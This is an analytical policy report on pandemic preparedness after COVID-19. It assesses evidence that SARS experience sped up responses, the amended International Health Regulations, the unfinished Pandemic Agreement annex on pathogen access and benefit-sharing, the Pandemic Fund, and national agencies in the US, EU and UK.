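Only West African Ebola led to major new international institutions. H1N1 led to a review that governments largely ignored. Nothing comparable followed Zika, which left thousands of babies with brain damage, or the polio declaration, though polio already had a large eradication programme. COVID-19 began too soon after the 2019 declaration for anyone to judge that declaration's effect. Four or five cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, but one success among them is a less encouraging record than the famous outbreaks suggest.

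In *OSINT BioGovernance Tool* (2026), Klycheva, James and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 21 biosecurity events between 1967 and 2026. They divided the path from an incident to effective rules into six stages and found that most events stalled at the third, when an official body has begun to investigate but has not produced recommendations. The evidence is weak because the study was a weekend hackathon entry, its underlying method is unpublished, and the team has not released its data. The team also used the AI model Claude to help estimate scores and acknowledged lacking deep experience in biosecurity.

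### Did experience help in 2020?

Taiwan's and South Korea's responses to COVID-19 suggest that living through one outbreak helps a country respond to the next. But their capable governments and geography may also explain their success. Taiwan is an island, and South Korea's only land border is closed.

Ru, Yang and Zou (2020), in *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic*, argue that SARS left an "imprint" that made people and governments react sooner to a similar virus. To test this, they first looked at Google searches from 20 to 31 January 2020 in 178 countries and territories, excluding mainland China. Only 25 of these had confirmed cases by the end of the month, so an outbreak at home was not yet the reason most people were searching.

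Google scores search interest from 0 to 100. The average score for "coronavirus" was 9.2, but places where SARS had killed people scored about 19 points higher than places similar in population, economic output, trade with China, current COVID-19 cases and continent. Without Asia, the difference was about 15 points.

They then examined how quickly 142 governments adopted the strictest form of six measures between January and May 2020. Their model estimates the chance that a government that has not yet adopted a measure will do so on a given day. The table, calculated from their coefficients, shows how many times greater that chance became when confirmed cases rose about 2.7-fold.

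| Measure | No SARS deaths in 2003 | SARS deaths in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing all schools | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Closing workplaces | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Cancelling public events | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Restricting gatherings | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Restricting movement within the country | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Controlling international travel | 1.2 | 2.1 |

Governments with experience of SARS deaths reacted more strongly to rising cases on all six measures. The percentages in Ru and colleagues' text are less useful. They write that the link between cases and school closures was 114.51% higher in countries with SARS deaths, which they got by dividing the extra effect of SARS (2.091) by the effect in other countries (1.826). The extra effect is already the comparison between the two groups, so dividing it gives a number with no clear meaning.

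The model also shows only how sharply governments reacted as cases rose, not whether they acted earlier overall. Because it counts only the strictest measures, it leaves out much of what Taiwan did well. Taiwan relied on border checks, contact tracing and masks, and never had to close its workplaces in 2020.

In the 2021 *Management Science* version, Ru and colleagues added that people in countries with SARS experience complied better with distancing rules. Stock markets in those countries also fell further when searches about the virus rose early, which suggests that investors there took the news seriously.

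The study only partly addresses the most obvious rival explanation, geography. Controlling for trade with China and for continent helps, as does leaving out Asia. But only ten places in the sample had SARS deaths, and by WHO's count just three of them were outside Asia: Canada with 43, and France and South Africa with one each. A single death in 2003 is unlikely to have had much lasting effect on France, which let its masks run out and suffered badly in 2020. The result outside Asia therefore depends on very few countries, whatever its statistical significance.

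State capacity is harder to rule out, because the study allows for economic output and population, and so roughly for wealth, but not for the quality of government. Brown, Dattilo and Rockey (2025), in *Explaining international differences in excess mortality due to Covid-19*, compared 162 countries by their excess deaths in 2020, meaning deaths above the normal number. They had too few countries to test dozens of possible explanations at once, so they searched a vast number of combinations for the factors that kept appearing in the best-fitting ones.

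The population's age mattered greatly. A country whose median age was ten years higher had about 0.5 more excess deaths per 1,000 people. Countries with a stronger rule of law did better. So did countries with more sea borders, perhaps because they could enforce quarantine more easily. These findings fit Taiwan and Singapore at least as well as the SARS explanation does. *Public health factors help explain cross country heterogeneity in excess death* points to another possible explanation, people's trust in their hospitals.

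Brown and colleagues also found that countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index, the best-known ranking of preparedness before 2020, had more excess deaths, other things being equal. The United States ranked first. Brown and colleagues suggest that countries at greater risk may have prepared more. Another possibility is that the index measured plans and laboratories but not whether a government would use them in time. By contrast, *The underlying factors of excess mortality in 2020*, a study of 79 countries, concluded that preparedness and state capacity were crucial.

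Brown and colleagues do not list experience with SARS among their possible explanations, so their findings don't show whether SARS left an imprint. They found weak signs that countries with more deaths from malaria had fewer excess deaths, which might reflect practice in handling infectious disease or some biological protection. *From disease- to people-centred pandemic management* suggests that preparing for Ebola may have helped Togo, which had no apparent excess deaths. But Togo also has a young population, and estimates of deaths are poor in much of Africa.

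Ru and colleagues call their evidence on COVID-19 outcomes "suggestive", and it is weaker than their evidence on attention and policy. They compared average cases and death rates in the two groups until May 2020, without adjusting for age, borders or any other factor.

The study may understate how much experience mattered, because its main comparison counts South Korea among the countries less affected by earlier outbreaks. South Korea was placed there because it had a few SARS cases but no deaths, although it had learned a great deal from MERS. Together, the study and the national cases make it likely that experience led to earlier attention and a faster start, but not that it explains most of the difference in deaths.

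People had also learned quite specific lessons. Hong Kong had prepared for an outbreak like SARS, and it kept COVID-19 under control for two years. In early 2022 a more contagious variant got past these controls, and about 9,000 people died within a few months, most of them elderly and not fully vaccinated.

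## What has COVID-19 changed in international health institutions?

Since COVID-19, governments have strengthened the International Health Regulations, adopted the text of a pandemic treaty and created a fund for preparedness in poorer countries. However, they have not finished the treaty, and the fund pays out only a few per cent of what poorer countries are thought to need. All three changes pass the first test of lasting change, because governments justified them by the danger of future pandemics, not only by COVID-19. The table shows how they stood on the other three tests in November 2026.

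| Change | Did governments adopt or fund it? | Has it lasted? | Did it work when needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amended International Health Regulations | Yes, in 2024 | In force since September 2025, but not in every country | No new pandemic has tested them |
| Pandemic Agreement | Only the main text, in May 2025 | Not yet in force | It cannot work yet |
| Pandemic Fund | Yes, in 2022 | Yes, but it depends on repeated donations | Hard to separate from other spending |
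| CEPI's expansion | Yes, but donors pledged less than it asked for | Yes | Its new goal is untested |
| WHO's new surveillance and response bodies | Yes, from 2020 | Yes, on a shrinking WHO budget | Mixed |

### A higher level of alarm

When WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic in March 2020, the word had no legal effect. Under the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, the Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a level above an ordinary international emergency.

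The Pandemic Agreement, whose full text WHO (2025) published with the resolution adopting it, uses the same definition. A pandemic emergency is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four conditions:

- it is spreading widely to and within several countries;
- it is exceeding the capacity of their health systems;
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption;
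- it requires rapid and better coordinated international action, involving the whole of government and society.

A high risk is enough to meet each of the first three conditions, so the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before a pandemic has happened. The World Bank's pandemic bonds, by contrast, paid out only after a set number of people had died. But someone still has to judge the risk on weak evidence. In January 2020 WHO's expert committee was divided over even the lower alarm, a week before the Director-General declared it. Such a committee may hesitate longer over a pandemic emergency.

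The declaration compels governments to do very little, since WHO's recommendations remain non-binding. The amendments also set up a committee to help countries carry out the Regulations and a mechanism to coordinate funding. This partly addresses the old problem of unfunded duties, but the mechanism does not itself provide money, and countries still face no penalties for non-compliance.

The amendments took effect fairly quickly because they bind every party that does not reject them in time. WHO's members adopted them in June 2024, and they entered into force in September 2025. The United States rejected them in July 2025, saying they threatened its sovereignty, and Italy and Israel were among the others that did. Canada accepted them later than most. They took effect there in May 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article hostile to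 the treaty from Rebel News, a right-wing Canadian outlet.

### What the Pandemic Agreement requires

The Pandemic Agreement is a separate treaty, which governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate. A committee of the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The full Assembly adopted it the next day, 20 May 2025.

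Much of the Agreement concerns the years between pandemics. Each party must strengthen its plans to prevent outbreaks and detect them early, including by reducing the risk that diseases spread from animals to people and managing the risks in laboratories. It must also train health workers, prepare its regulators to approve new medical products quickly and monitor its own readiness.

Other duties respond to what went wrong with COVID-19 vaccines. A government that pays for research on vaccines or drugs must have a policy on attaching conditions that help poorer countries get them, such as affordable prices or licences for other manufacturers. During a pandemic, it should try to publish the terms of its purchase contracts and must consider setting aside part of what it buys for countries in difficulty. WHO will also run a network to find, buy and deliver medical supplies.

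Most of these duties are loosely worded. Many apply only "as appropriate" or "subject to the availability of resources", and companies transfer technology only on terms "mutually agreed". The parties will report their progress to a body that can make recommendations but must be "non-punitive". A party can give notice to leave once the Agreement has been in force for it for two years, and its withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice. The Agreement also states that it gives WHO no authority to impose lockdowns, vaccination or travel bans, the powers that many of the treaty's opponents feared.

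Like the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the WHO Pandemic Agreement relies on reports and common interest. The main exception is its commitment on vaccines, tests and treatments, which depends on an unfinished annex.

Under Article 31, no government can sign the Agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex. The Agreement then enters into force 30 days after the sixtieth ratification. Requiring the annex first probably protects developing countries, because if the rest of the treaty could take effect without it, richer countries would obtain promises of better surveillance and have less reason to settle what they must provide in return. However, a dispute over the annex can also delay the rest of the treaty, including duties that hardly anyone opposes.

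The Assembly asked governments to follow the Agreement voluntarily if a pandemic emergency came first. The request would have the same weakness as the voluntary guidelines on nuclear accidents that existed before Chernobyl, since governments could ignore it in an emergency.

### Pathogens in return for vaccines

The annex is supposed to create a system for Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing, or PABS. Scientists need samples of a new virus, or at least its genetic sequence, to develop vaccines and tests. But the country that supplies them may be unable to buy those products. This is why Indonesia stopped sending influenza samples to WHO in 2007. The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, reports that developing countries feared being cut off from vaccines, tests and treatments again, as they were at the start of COVID-19.

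Article 12 of the Agreement sets out the bargain, and the negotiators have broadly accepted the order of the first steps:

1. A country detects a pathogen, identifies it, assesses the risk and notifies WHO.
2. It makes samples and genetic sequences available through approved laboratories and databases. Each sample and sequence carries a permanent identifier, so that others can trace where it came from.
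3. Manufacturers that take part sign legally binding contracts with WHO.
4. If WHO declares a pandemic emergency, each of these manufacturers gives WHO rapid access to a share of its vaccines, tests and treatments for that disease. The target is 20% of production as it leaves the factory, with at least 10% as a donation and the rest at affordable prices.
5. WHO distributes the products according to risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries.

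For example, a company making 100 million doses a month would donate at least 10 million to WHO and aim to reserve another 10 million at an affordable price. It could sell the other 80 million to whoever paid most. Because the share comes from current production, poorer countries would not have to wait until richer ones had bought all they wanted.

Twenty per cent is still a modest share, since low- and middle-income countries have more than four fifths of the world's people. They would have to make or buy most of their doses elsewhere. Manufacturers could also provide less than 20%, because that figure is a target that allows "flexibility" for each of them, and only the 10% donation is a firm minimum.

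A similar arrangement already exists for influenza, under the framework governments agreed after Indonesia's protest. WHO's *Six years after COVID-19’s global alarm* (2026) reports 19 contracts with manufacturers, which secure more than 900 million vaccine doses for a future influenza pandemic, along with drugs, tests and syringes. So companies will sign such contracts, at least for a familiar virus with an established vaccine market. Nobody has yet had to collect the doses in a pandemic, when the companies' home governments may want them too.

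### Why the annex is unfinished

The hardest problem is that a genetic sequence is easy to copy. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the sequence of the new coronavirus, and within days companies began designing vaccines without needing a sample or having to sign anything. Supporters of open data regard this as a great success, since more people would have died if there had been a delay. It is also a warning to any country that finds a new virus, because the country loses its bargaining power once the sequence is public.

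*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), written for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, compares the two models that negotiators are considering. Under the African countries' "federated" model, each country or region would keep control of its samples and raw data, and users would have to accept binding conditions before getting access. The European Union's "hybrid" model would connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules and offer several ways to obtain data. Both models include contracts, a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, and identifiers for tracing samples.

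If a laboratory in Kenya sequenced a dangerous new virus, the federated model would keep the sequence in a Kenyan or regional database, and a German company would register there and sign a contract with WHO before using it. Under the hybrid model, the company might find the sequence through a database it already uses. The federated model makes it harder to take the data and give nothing back, but the hybrid model is easier to join, and a system that few companies join will not supply many vaccines.

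The parties also disagree about how much of the contract terms the annex should set out. In December 2025 more than 80 countries proposed complete standard contracts. The European Union and other industrialised countries warned that heavy obligations from the first stage of research could slow science, burden small companies and encourage people to bypass the system. They prefer minimum requirements in the annex, with WHO negotiating the details with each company. Developing countries want the terms settled now, because WHO would negotiate from a weak position during an emergency.

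Developing countries' position has been consistent. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that virtually every regional group that spoke at the start of the September 2026 round raised the subject of contracts. A later article, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026), quotes Algeria's objection, on behalf of African countries, to "access by design and benefit by convenience". Pakistan responded to the argument that companies can find sequences anyway by saying that "availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access".

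Pakistan's reply is more convincing about trust than about bargaining power. A company may value a legal and reliable source of data, but it will not pay much for a sequence that a competitor can download freely. The system therefore needs most of the important laboratories to take part, or a rule that obliges companies to share benefits wherever they got the sequence.

Countries also disagree about when commitments to supply products should begin. The 20% target applies only in a pandemic emergency. For an ordinary international emergency, the Agreement requires the annex to contain provisions on benefits but sets no percentage. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that some developed countries want access to pathogens that could cause such an emergency without committing themselves to supply products at that stage. A delegate from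 a developing country told him that, without that commitment, countries could not accept a duty to share pathogens either. Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that favours developing countries, but the objection is reasonable, because an outbreak dangerous enough to require samples probably also requires vaccines.

The negotiators still have to define "pathogen". In September they came close to agreeing to combine a list of known pathogens with criteria for new ones, but then disagreed over whether to describe the system as "comprised of" these pathogens or "including" them. Many developing countries prefer "comprised of" because it shows exactly what they must share. Most developed countries prefer "including", which would leave room for other pathogens.

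Developed countries also want a country to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Others want to assess the risk first, since scientists may find a new virus in remote wildlife that poses no immediate threat to people. The European Union fears that governments would use this as an excuse not to report. Both concerns are reasonable. Premature reports could waste attention and damage trade, but a government that doesn't want to report could prolong its assessment indefinitely.

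### The deadline that moved

The Assembly had asked for the annex by its meeting in May 2026. Early that month the negotiators admitted that they needed more time, according to a WHO announcement reprinted in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). On 22 May the Assembly extended the talks for a year. It allowed for a special session in late 2026 if the talks finished sooner, but Buder found that negotiators thought this unlikely.

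The UN General Assembly urged them on in a political declaration that autumn. The ninth formal round nevertheless ended on 13 November without a final text. Da Silva Nunes described "significant progress" on both access and benefits, according to *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP carried by Boursorama. Three more rounds will follow between January and March 2027, before the new deadline in May.

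Governments adopted the two nuclear conventions five months after Chernobyl, but they still have no pandemic treaty in force almost seven years after the first reports of COVID-19. The difference lies in what the agreements demand, not in COVID-19 being a weaker shock. The nuclear conventions required little of anyone, while under the PABS annex, companies would give away products and countries would give up control of valuable data. Unlike the makers of CFCs, who could expect to sell the substitutes, a vaccine manufacturer has little to gain from a rule that reserves part of its output during a shortage.

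Delay may make agreement harder. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) quotes Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who co-chaired the final stage of the original talks. She worried that long negotiations would lose the diplomats and health experts who had been there from the start. She returned in November as co-chair of the talks on the annex, which preserves some of that experience.

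If the Assembly adopts the annex in 2027, each government will still have to decide whether to ratify the Agreement. The amended Regulations took effect for every country that did not object, but the Agreement needs sixty countries to ratify it, at a time when COVID-19 is no longer a high priority for governments.

### Pledges, grants and needs

The Pandemic Fund, which WHO and the World Bank helped found in 2022, gives poorer countries grants for laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff. Donors initially pledged about $2 billion, and in 2024 the Fund asked for another $2 billion. Grants from its first three rounds total more than $1.2 billion, for 67 projects in 98 countries, according to a WHO statement of February 2026.

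That is about $400 million a round. Clark and Sirleaf estimate that poorer countries need an extra $10–15 billion a year from abroad, and one such round each year would cover roughly 3 or 4% of that.

WHO adds that the grants helped to "catalyse" another $11 billion. This makes the Fund look much larger, but governments and development banks might have spent some of that money on health anyway. The total alone does not show whether grants more often persuaded governments to start new projects, such as building a laboratory, or joined projects already under way.

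The Fund improves on the pandemic bonds by paying for preparedness before an outbreak, which gives a country some protection against many diseases, not only the next pandemic. But the Fund must keep asking donors for money, and they may lose interest. Several years after a fund is adopted, it may still be unclear whether it will last.

CEPI, the vaccine coalition that grew out of the West African Ebola epidemic, funded several COVID-19 vaccines and helped run COVAX, the programme that supplied doses to poorer countries. In 2021 CEPI proposed the "100 Days Mission", which aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. The first COVID-19 vaccine to be authorised after full trials took more than three times as long.

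CEPI asked for $3.5 billion to carry out its 2022–2026 plans. At a summit in London in March 2022, when COVID-19 was still killing thousands of people a week, donors pledged a little over $1.5 billion, about 44% of the request. If donors would not pay the full amount then, they seem unlikely to be more generous later.

WHO itself has added a number of new bodies, which its February statement lists:

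- a centre for epidemic intelligence, whose software searches public sources for signs of outbreaks and supports more than 110 countries;
- a network for genetic surveillance, through which more than 110 countries have improved their ability to track pathogens;
- the BioHub, through which countries voluntarily share samples;
- the Global Health Emergency Corps, set up in 2023 to send experts and connect the people who lead emergency responses;
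- a centre in Cape Town that helps manufacturers in poorer countries learn to make mRNA vaccines.

These figures mostly count activity and do not measure how many outbreaks the software detected earlier than officials would have without it. The BioHub's numbers are also small, with 34 virus variants acquired since late 2020 and 25 shipments to 13 laboratories. WHO's much older influenza network processes more than 12 million samples a year. The comparison is a little unfair because influenza is more common than the viruses the BioHub handles, but it suggests that voluntary sharing has not made the PABS annex unnecessary.

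### The American withdrawal

COVID-19 led other governments to give WHO more responsibilities, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States, WHO's largest donor, to leave, partly because of the organisation's handling of the pandemic. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, after the required year's notice.

The United States had contributed about $1.3 billion to WHO in 2022–23, and it left without paying about $260 million in membership fees. WHO had planned a core budget of $5.3 billion for 2026–27. WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025) records that members approved $4.2 billion, about a fifth less, four months after Trump announced the withdrawal and eight months before it took effect. Other donors were also reducing aid, so the United States does not account for the whole cut. By November 2025, WHO expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by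 mid-2026.

The other members responded by raising their membership fees by 20%, the second such increase. PAHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly concludes* also reports further pledges of at least $210 million, about a sixth of the American contribution for 2022–23. Fees should make up half of the core budget by 2030–31. WHO can spend fees on its own priorities, while donors often reserve voluntary contributions for theirs. Relying less on a few donors should make WHO harder for one government to damage.

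The withdrawal also affects the Agreement, because American companies made two of the most widely used COVID-19 vaccines in rich countries. These companies might still sign contracts directly with WHO, but a government outside the treaty would have no duty under it to let the vaccines leave the country. Amprou named the withdrawal as one of the tensions that repeatedly disrupted the original negotiations. The negotiations still produced a text, but the American share of vaccine production would be difficult to replace.

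### Is the world better prepared?

In February 2026, WHO answered "yes and no" to the question of whether the world was better prepared for the next pandemic. It said countries had taken real steps, but the gains were fragile and uneven, and governments were moving money from health to defence. Three months later, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB), an independent group of political leaders and experts that WHO and the World Bank set up in 2018, concluded that the world was not safer from pandemics. GPMB's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) argues that a decade of investment has not kept up with the growing risk.

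These answers are compatible, because countries can be better prepared for a pandemic but no safer if the risk has grown faster than their preparedness. WHO mainly counted what governments and its own staff had built. The GPMB asked whether this was enough, given more frequent outbreaks, environmental damage, international tension and falling aid.

The GPMB uses 90 indicators, grouped into risk, preparedness and impact. Its 2026 report concentrates on impact, so it is a better guide to how badly outbreaks hurt societies than to how well any particular reform works. Impact also depends on the pathogen, because a deadly virus can do great harm even in a well-prepared country and a mild one may do little anywhere.

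The Independent Panel, led by Clark and Sirleaf, used another standard: whether governments had carried out the reforms it proposed in 2021. It had called for a treaty within six months, $5–10 billion a year in new preparedness money, and authority for WHO to publish outbreak reports and investigate outbreaks without waiting for a government's permission. By that standard the record is poor. The treaty is years late, the Pandemic Fund is far smaller than the panel proposed, and governments have not given WHO a right to enter a country that refuses it. But the panel's recommendations are not a neutral measure of safety, because some may have been unrealistic and a country can become safer in ways the panel did not propose.

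WHO, the GPMB and the Panel all have a stake in their conclusions. WHO needs to show donors that their money achieves something and should continue, so "yes and no" is a convenient answer. The GPMB's mandate ends in 2026, and its first recommendation is to create a permanent, independent body to monitor pandemic risk. The Panel's leaders want governments to adopt their own proposals. Their conclusions may still be right, but the most useful evidence is what happened in actual outbreaks.

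### The outbreaks since COVID-19

WHO's best evidence comes from outbreaks of Ebola and the related Marburg virus. In its February statement, WHO claims that health workers contained the latest outbreaks in a fraction of the time it took in West Africa a decade earlier, with limited spread and lower death rates.

The claim about speed and spread is well founded. In September 2024 Rwanda detected an outbreak of Marburg, which had no approved vaccine. An experimental vaccine arrived within about nine days, and 15 of the 66 people known to have been infected died. In September 2025 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak in Kasai province. It ended in December after 64 cases, whereas the West African Ebola epidemic lasted more than two years and infected over 28,000 people.

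The claim about death rates is only partly right. Rwanda's rate of 23% was low for Marburg. In Kasai, however, Ebola killed 45 people, about 70% of those infected, compared with roughly 40% of reported cases in West Africa. All ten people known to have caught Marburg in Tanzania in early 2025 died. The numbers are small, and late diagnosis in remote places may explain much of the difference, but the figures do not show a general improvement in survival.

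The reforms after COVID-19 also deserve only part of the credit for these responses. The Ebola vaccine used in Kasai had already proved effective during the West African epidemic, and BARDA, a US agency Congress created during the H5N1 scare, had helped pay for the Marburg vaccine. WHO's newer bodies may have helped to coordinate the responses, but the most important tools came from work prompted by earlier warnings. This is an encouraging sign that preparedness can last, but it makes the reforms after COVID-19 harder to judge.

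Mpox was a less successful test. The disease, a relative of smallpox, spread widely in central Africa, and WHO declared an international emergency in August 2024. According to the GPMB, vaccines reached the affected low-income countries almost two years after the outbreak began, compared with 17 months for COVID-19. Even a perfect 100 Days Mission would not have prevented the delay, because American regulators had already approved a suitable vaccine in 2019. The delay came mainly from problems with money, approvals and distribution, which the Pandemic Agreement was meant to address.

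Successes in Rwanda and Kasai had not protected the region from further outbreaks. By September 2026, health authorities were responding to another Ebola emergency in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Patnaik (2026), in *Sovereign Control Over Pathogen Information*, notes that diplomats in Geneva were discussing the details of the PABS system at the same time.

A finished annex might not have helped much in the mpox and Ebola outbreaks. They mostly affected one region, so they probably would not have qualified as pandemic emergencies, and the 20% target would not have applied. The affected countries would instead have received whatever benefits the annex set for smaller emergencies, which negotiators still disagree on.

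## What has COVID-19 changed in national and regional preparedness?

National governments and their agencies still do most of the work of finding and stopping outbreaks. After COVID-19, the United States and the European Union each created a new body to prepare for the next pandemic, the United Kingdom reorganised its public health agency, and African governments gave theirs more independence. By late 2026 the European, British and African bodies were still operating, though on tighter budgets than during the emergency. The US government had left its new office unstaffed and cancelled much of its research on pandemic vaccines.

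### The White House pandemic office

In December 2022 Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR), with support from both parties, to advise the president and coordinate the federal agencies that deal with outbreaks. According to AABB (2023), an association for specialists in blood and cell therapies, the office replaced the White House teams for COVID-19 and mpox. Paul Friedrichs, a retired major general, became its first director in August 2023.

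The White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) wrote a playbook for responding to outbreaks and led the domestic response to mpox and bird flu. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* puts its peak staff at 15, while a Think Global Health article by one of the office's former leaders puts it at more than 20. Six staff remained when President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and all had left by the end of June. In July, Gerald Parker, who ran a separate biosecurity team at the National Security Council, resigned.

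OPPR had no staff for a year. In July 2026 the administration appointed Sara Brenner, an official on loan from the health department, as its head and only staff member. A former White House official told NOTUS that nobody could run such an office "as an army of one". The White House replied that three of its councils were jointly handling preparedness with the agencies. CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post* reports that on 30 November Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. made Brenner acting commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Running the FDA is a full-time job, so OPPR will in practice have no staff again unless somebody replaces her.

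The Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) passes the first two tests of lasting change, since Congress named the danger and created a body to deal with it, but fails the third. The global health security office had already failed that test when the White House dissolved it in 2018. President Biden restored it, but by mid-2025 it had no director.

Nikki Romanik argues in *Congress Must Protect the CDC From Politics* that Congress should write the scientific independence of American health agencies into law, because it rested on administrative policies that a new secretary can discard. She was OPPR's deputy director, and the fate of her old office suggests that a law may not be enough, since Congress can require the White House to have an office but cannot easily make a president staff it.

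### Cancelled vaccine projects

The regular budget of the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which dates from the H5N1 scare of the 2000s, rose from about $560 million in 2020 to about $1 billion in 2024. But in August 2025 the US health department, HHS, announced that BARDA would end 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million and start no new ones.

An mRNA vaccine contains genetic instructions that cells use to make a harmless piece of a virus, which trains the immune system to recognise the virus. Kennedy said that the data showed such vaccines "fail to protect effectively" against upper respiratory infections like COVID-19 and flu. HHS planned to move the money to other types of vaccine, such as those made from whole viruses. It let a few final-stage contracts continue and did not change its support for other uses of mRNA.

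Kennedy has a point about infection, because COVID-19 vaccines' protection against mild illness fades within months. But in a pandemic, a government most needs a vaccine that prevents deaths and arrives early. The vaccine expert Paul Offit estimated that mRNA vaccines saved around 3 million American lives, according to BioSpace's *After a brief storm of political headwinds, mRNA is back*. Manufacturers can also make these vaccines faster than older types and, at least in theory, adapt them to a new virus by changing the genetic code. That matters more for an unknown virus than for seasonal flu, where there are months to prepare.

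The biggest single loss had come three months earlier, in May 2025, when HHS cancelled a Moderna project that was mainly meant to develop an mRNA vaccine against H5 bird flu. CIDRAP's *HHS cancels funding for Moderna’s candidate H5 avian flu and pandemic vaccines* reports that Moderna had received $176 million for the work in July 2024 and another $590 million in January 2025. On the day of the cancellation, the company announced good early results from its first trials.

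Moderna has continued without the US money and has begun a final-stage trial that aims to enrol about 4,000 adults in the United States and Britain, BioPharma Dive reports. CEPI, the international vaccine coalition, agreed to contribute about $54 million, roughly 7% of what HHS had withdrawn. In return, BioSpace reports, Moderna will reserve 20% of its manufacturing capacity for this vaccine to supply poorer countries at affordable prices. The vaccine may therefore still be available when it is needed, but the US government has given up much of its influence over when it becomes available and who gets it.

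### Sewage, forecasts and infected cows

During COVID-19 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up two new programmes to detect and forecast outbreaks. In September 2020 it started a national system for testing wastewater. Infected people shed traces of many viruses into the sewers, so laboratories can detect a rise in infections even if nobody gets tested. In 2022 the CDC used $200 million of emergency money to open a centre that was meant to forecast epidemics roughly as the weather service forecasts storms.

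Neither tool has a secure future. In its 2026 budget proposal, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut funding for wastewater monitoring from about $125 million a year to $25 million. The CDC has also lost some 3,000 people, about a quarter of its staff, through layoffs and voluntary departures, according to union figures in The Straits Times' *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic?*. A forecasting model is of little use without epidemiologists to collect the data and officials to act on the results.

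H5N1 was an early test of these tools. In March 2024, American officials confirmed that the virus was infecting dairy cattle, which nobody had expected. Genetic evidence suggests that it had jumped from birds to cattle around the end of 2023 and had been spreading for several months by then. Researchers then found it in the sewage of several Texas cities, but they could not tell whether anyone was ill, since the traces might have come from birds or from milk poured down the drain.

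The federal government at first required H5N1 tests only for milk-producing cows about to cross a state line. It did not start a national milk testing programme until December 2024. By the end of 2025 the virus had infected more than 1,000 herds and about 70 people, most of them farm workers with mild symptoms. A patient in Louisiana who had been exposed to birds died. There was no sign of person-to-person spread, and the CDC ended its emergency response in July 2025.

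In 2005, H5N1 prompted a large preparedness budget before it had infected any Americans. Twenty years later the virus was infecting Americans at work, and HHS cancelled its largest new contract for a vaccine. The danger had arguably come closer, but it looked smaller because most of the infected American farm workers had little more than sore eyes, whereas about half of the people known to have caught H5N1 by 2005 had died. Near misses reassure people in this way, but mild cases can be a poor guide to future risk because a virus that spreads among thousands of cows has many chances to change.

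Partisanship and how the United States divides responsibility also explain some of the difference. The agriculture department oversees cattle, the FDA oversees milk, and the CDC can investigate on a farm only if the state invites it. OPPR had tried to bridge these gaps. Goodman reports in *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness* that it held regular meetings between the agencies until 20 January 2025, the day the presidency changed hands.

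### The European Union

The European Commission set up the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA) in September 2021. HERA is a department of the Commission, not an independent agency, so the Commission could create it within months. It received €6 billion for 2022–27 to identify threats and to buy or stockpile vaccines and drugs.

HERA pays vaccine makers to keep factories ready. In 2023 the Commission signed contracts that reserve capacity to make up to 325 million doses a year in an emergency, at about €160 million a year. That is roughly 50 cents per potential dose, before any are made or bought. No one will know whether the factories can switch over in time until there is an emergency.

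The EU also passed a law on serious cross-border threats to health in November 2022. Every member state must have a preparedness plan and report on it every three years, and the EU's disease agency assesses the plans. The Commission can now declare a public health emergency for the EU without waiting for WHO, which makes it easier to buy supplies jointly and monitor shortages. National governments still run their own health systems, and the Commission can recommend improvements to a weak plan but not impose them.

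The response to H5N1 is some evidence that these arrangements work. In June 2024 the Commission arranged for 15 countries to buy up to 665,000 doses of an existing bird flu vaccine, with an option on 40 million more. That summer, Finland began offering the vaccine to people who worked with animals. The United States had millions of doses of similar vaccines in preparation but never offered them to dairy workers. American officials had reasons for holding back, since the illness was mild and the virus was not spreading between people. Still, only Europe found out how many workers would accept a vaccine and how long it took to deliver.

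### The United Kingdom

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) began work in October 2021, combining the infectious-disease side of its predecessor, Public Health England, with the test-and-trace service that the government had built quickly in 2020. Its spending fell sharply after free mass testing in England ended in April 2022. A year later officials stopped the national infection survey, which had tested random households and was one of the world's best sources on how many people had the virus. UKHSA has survived several changes of prime minister and one change of governing party.

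Britain has also examined its mistakes more thoroughly than most countries, through a public inquiry under a retired judge, Baroness Hallett. Her first report, in July 2024, concluded that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic, an influenza it expected to manage rather than prevent. The report made ten recommendations, including a pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent statutory body to check on preparedness. In January 2025 the government accepted many of them, at least in part, but did not commit to creating the independent body. The government held a large national exercise that autumn.

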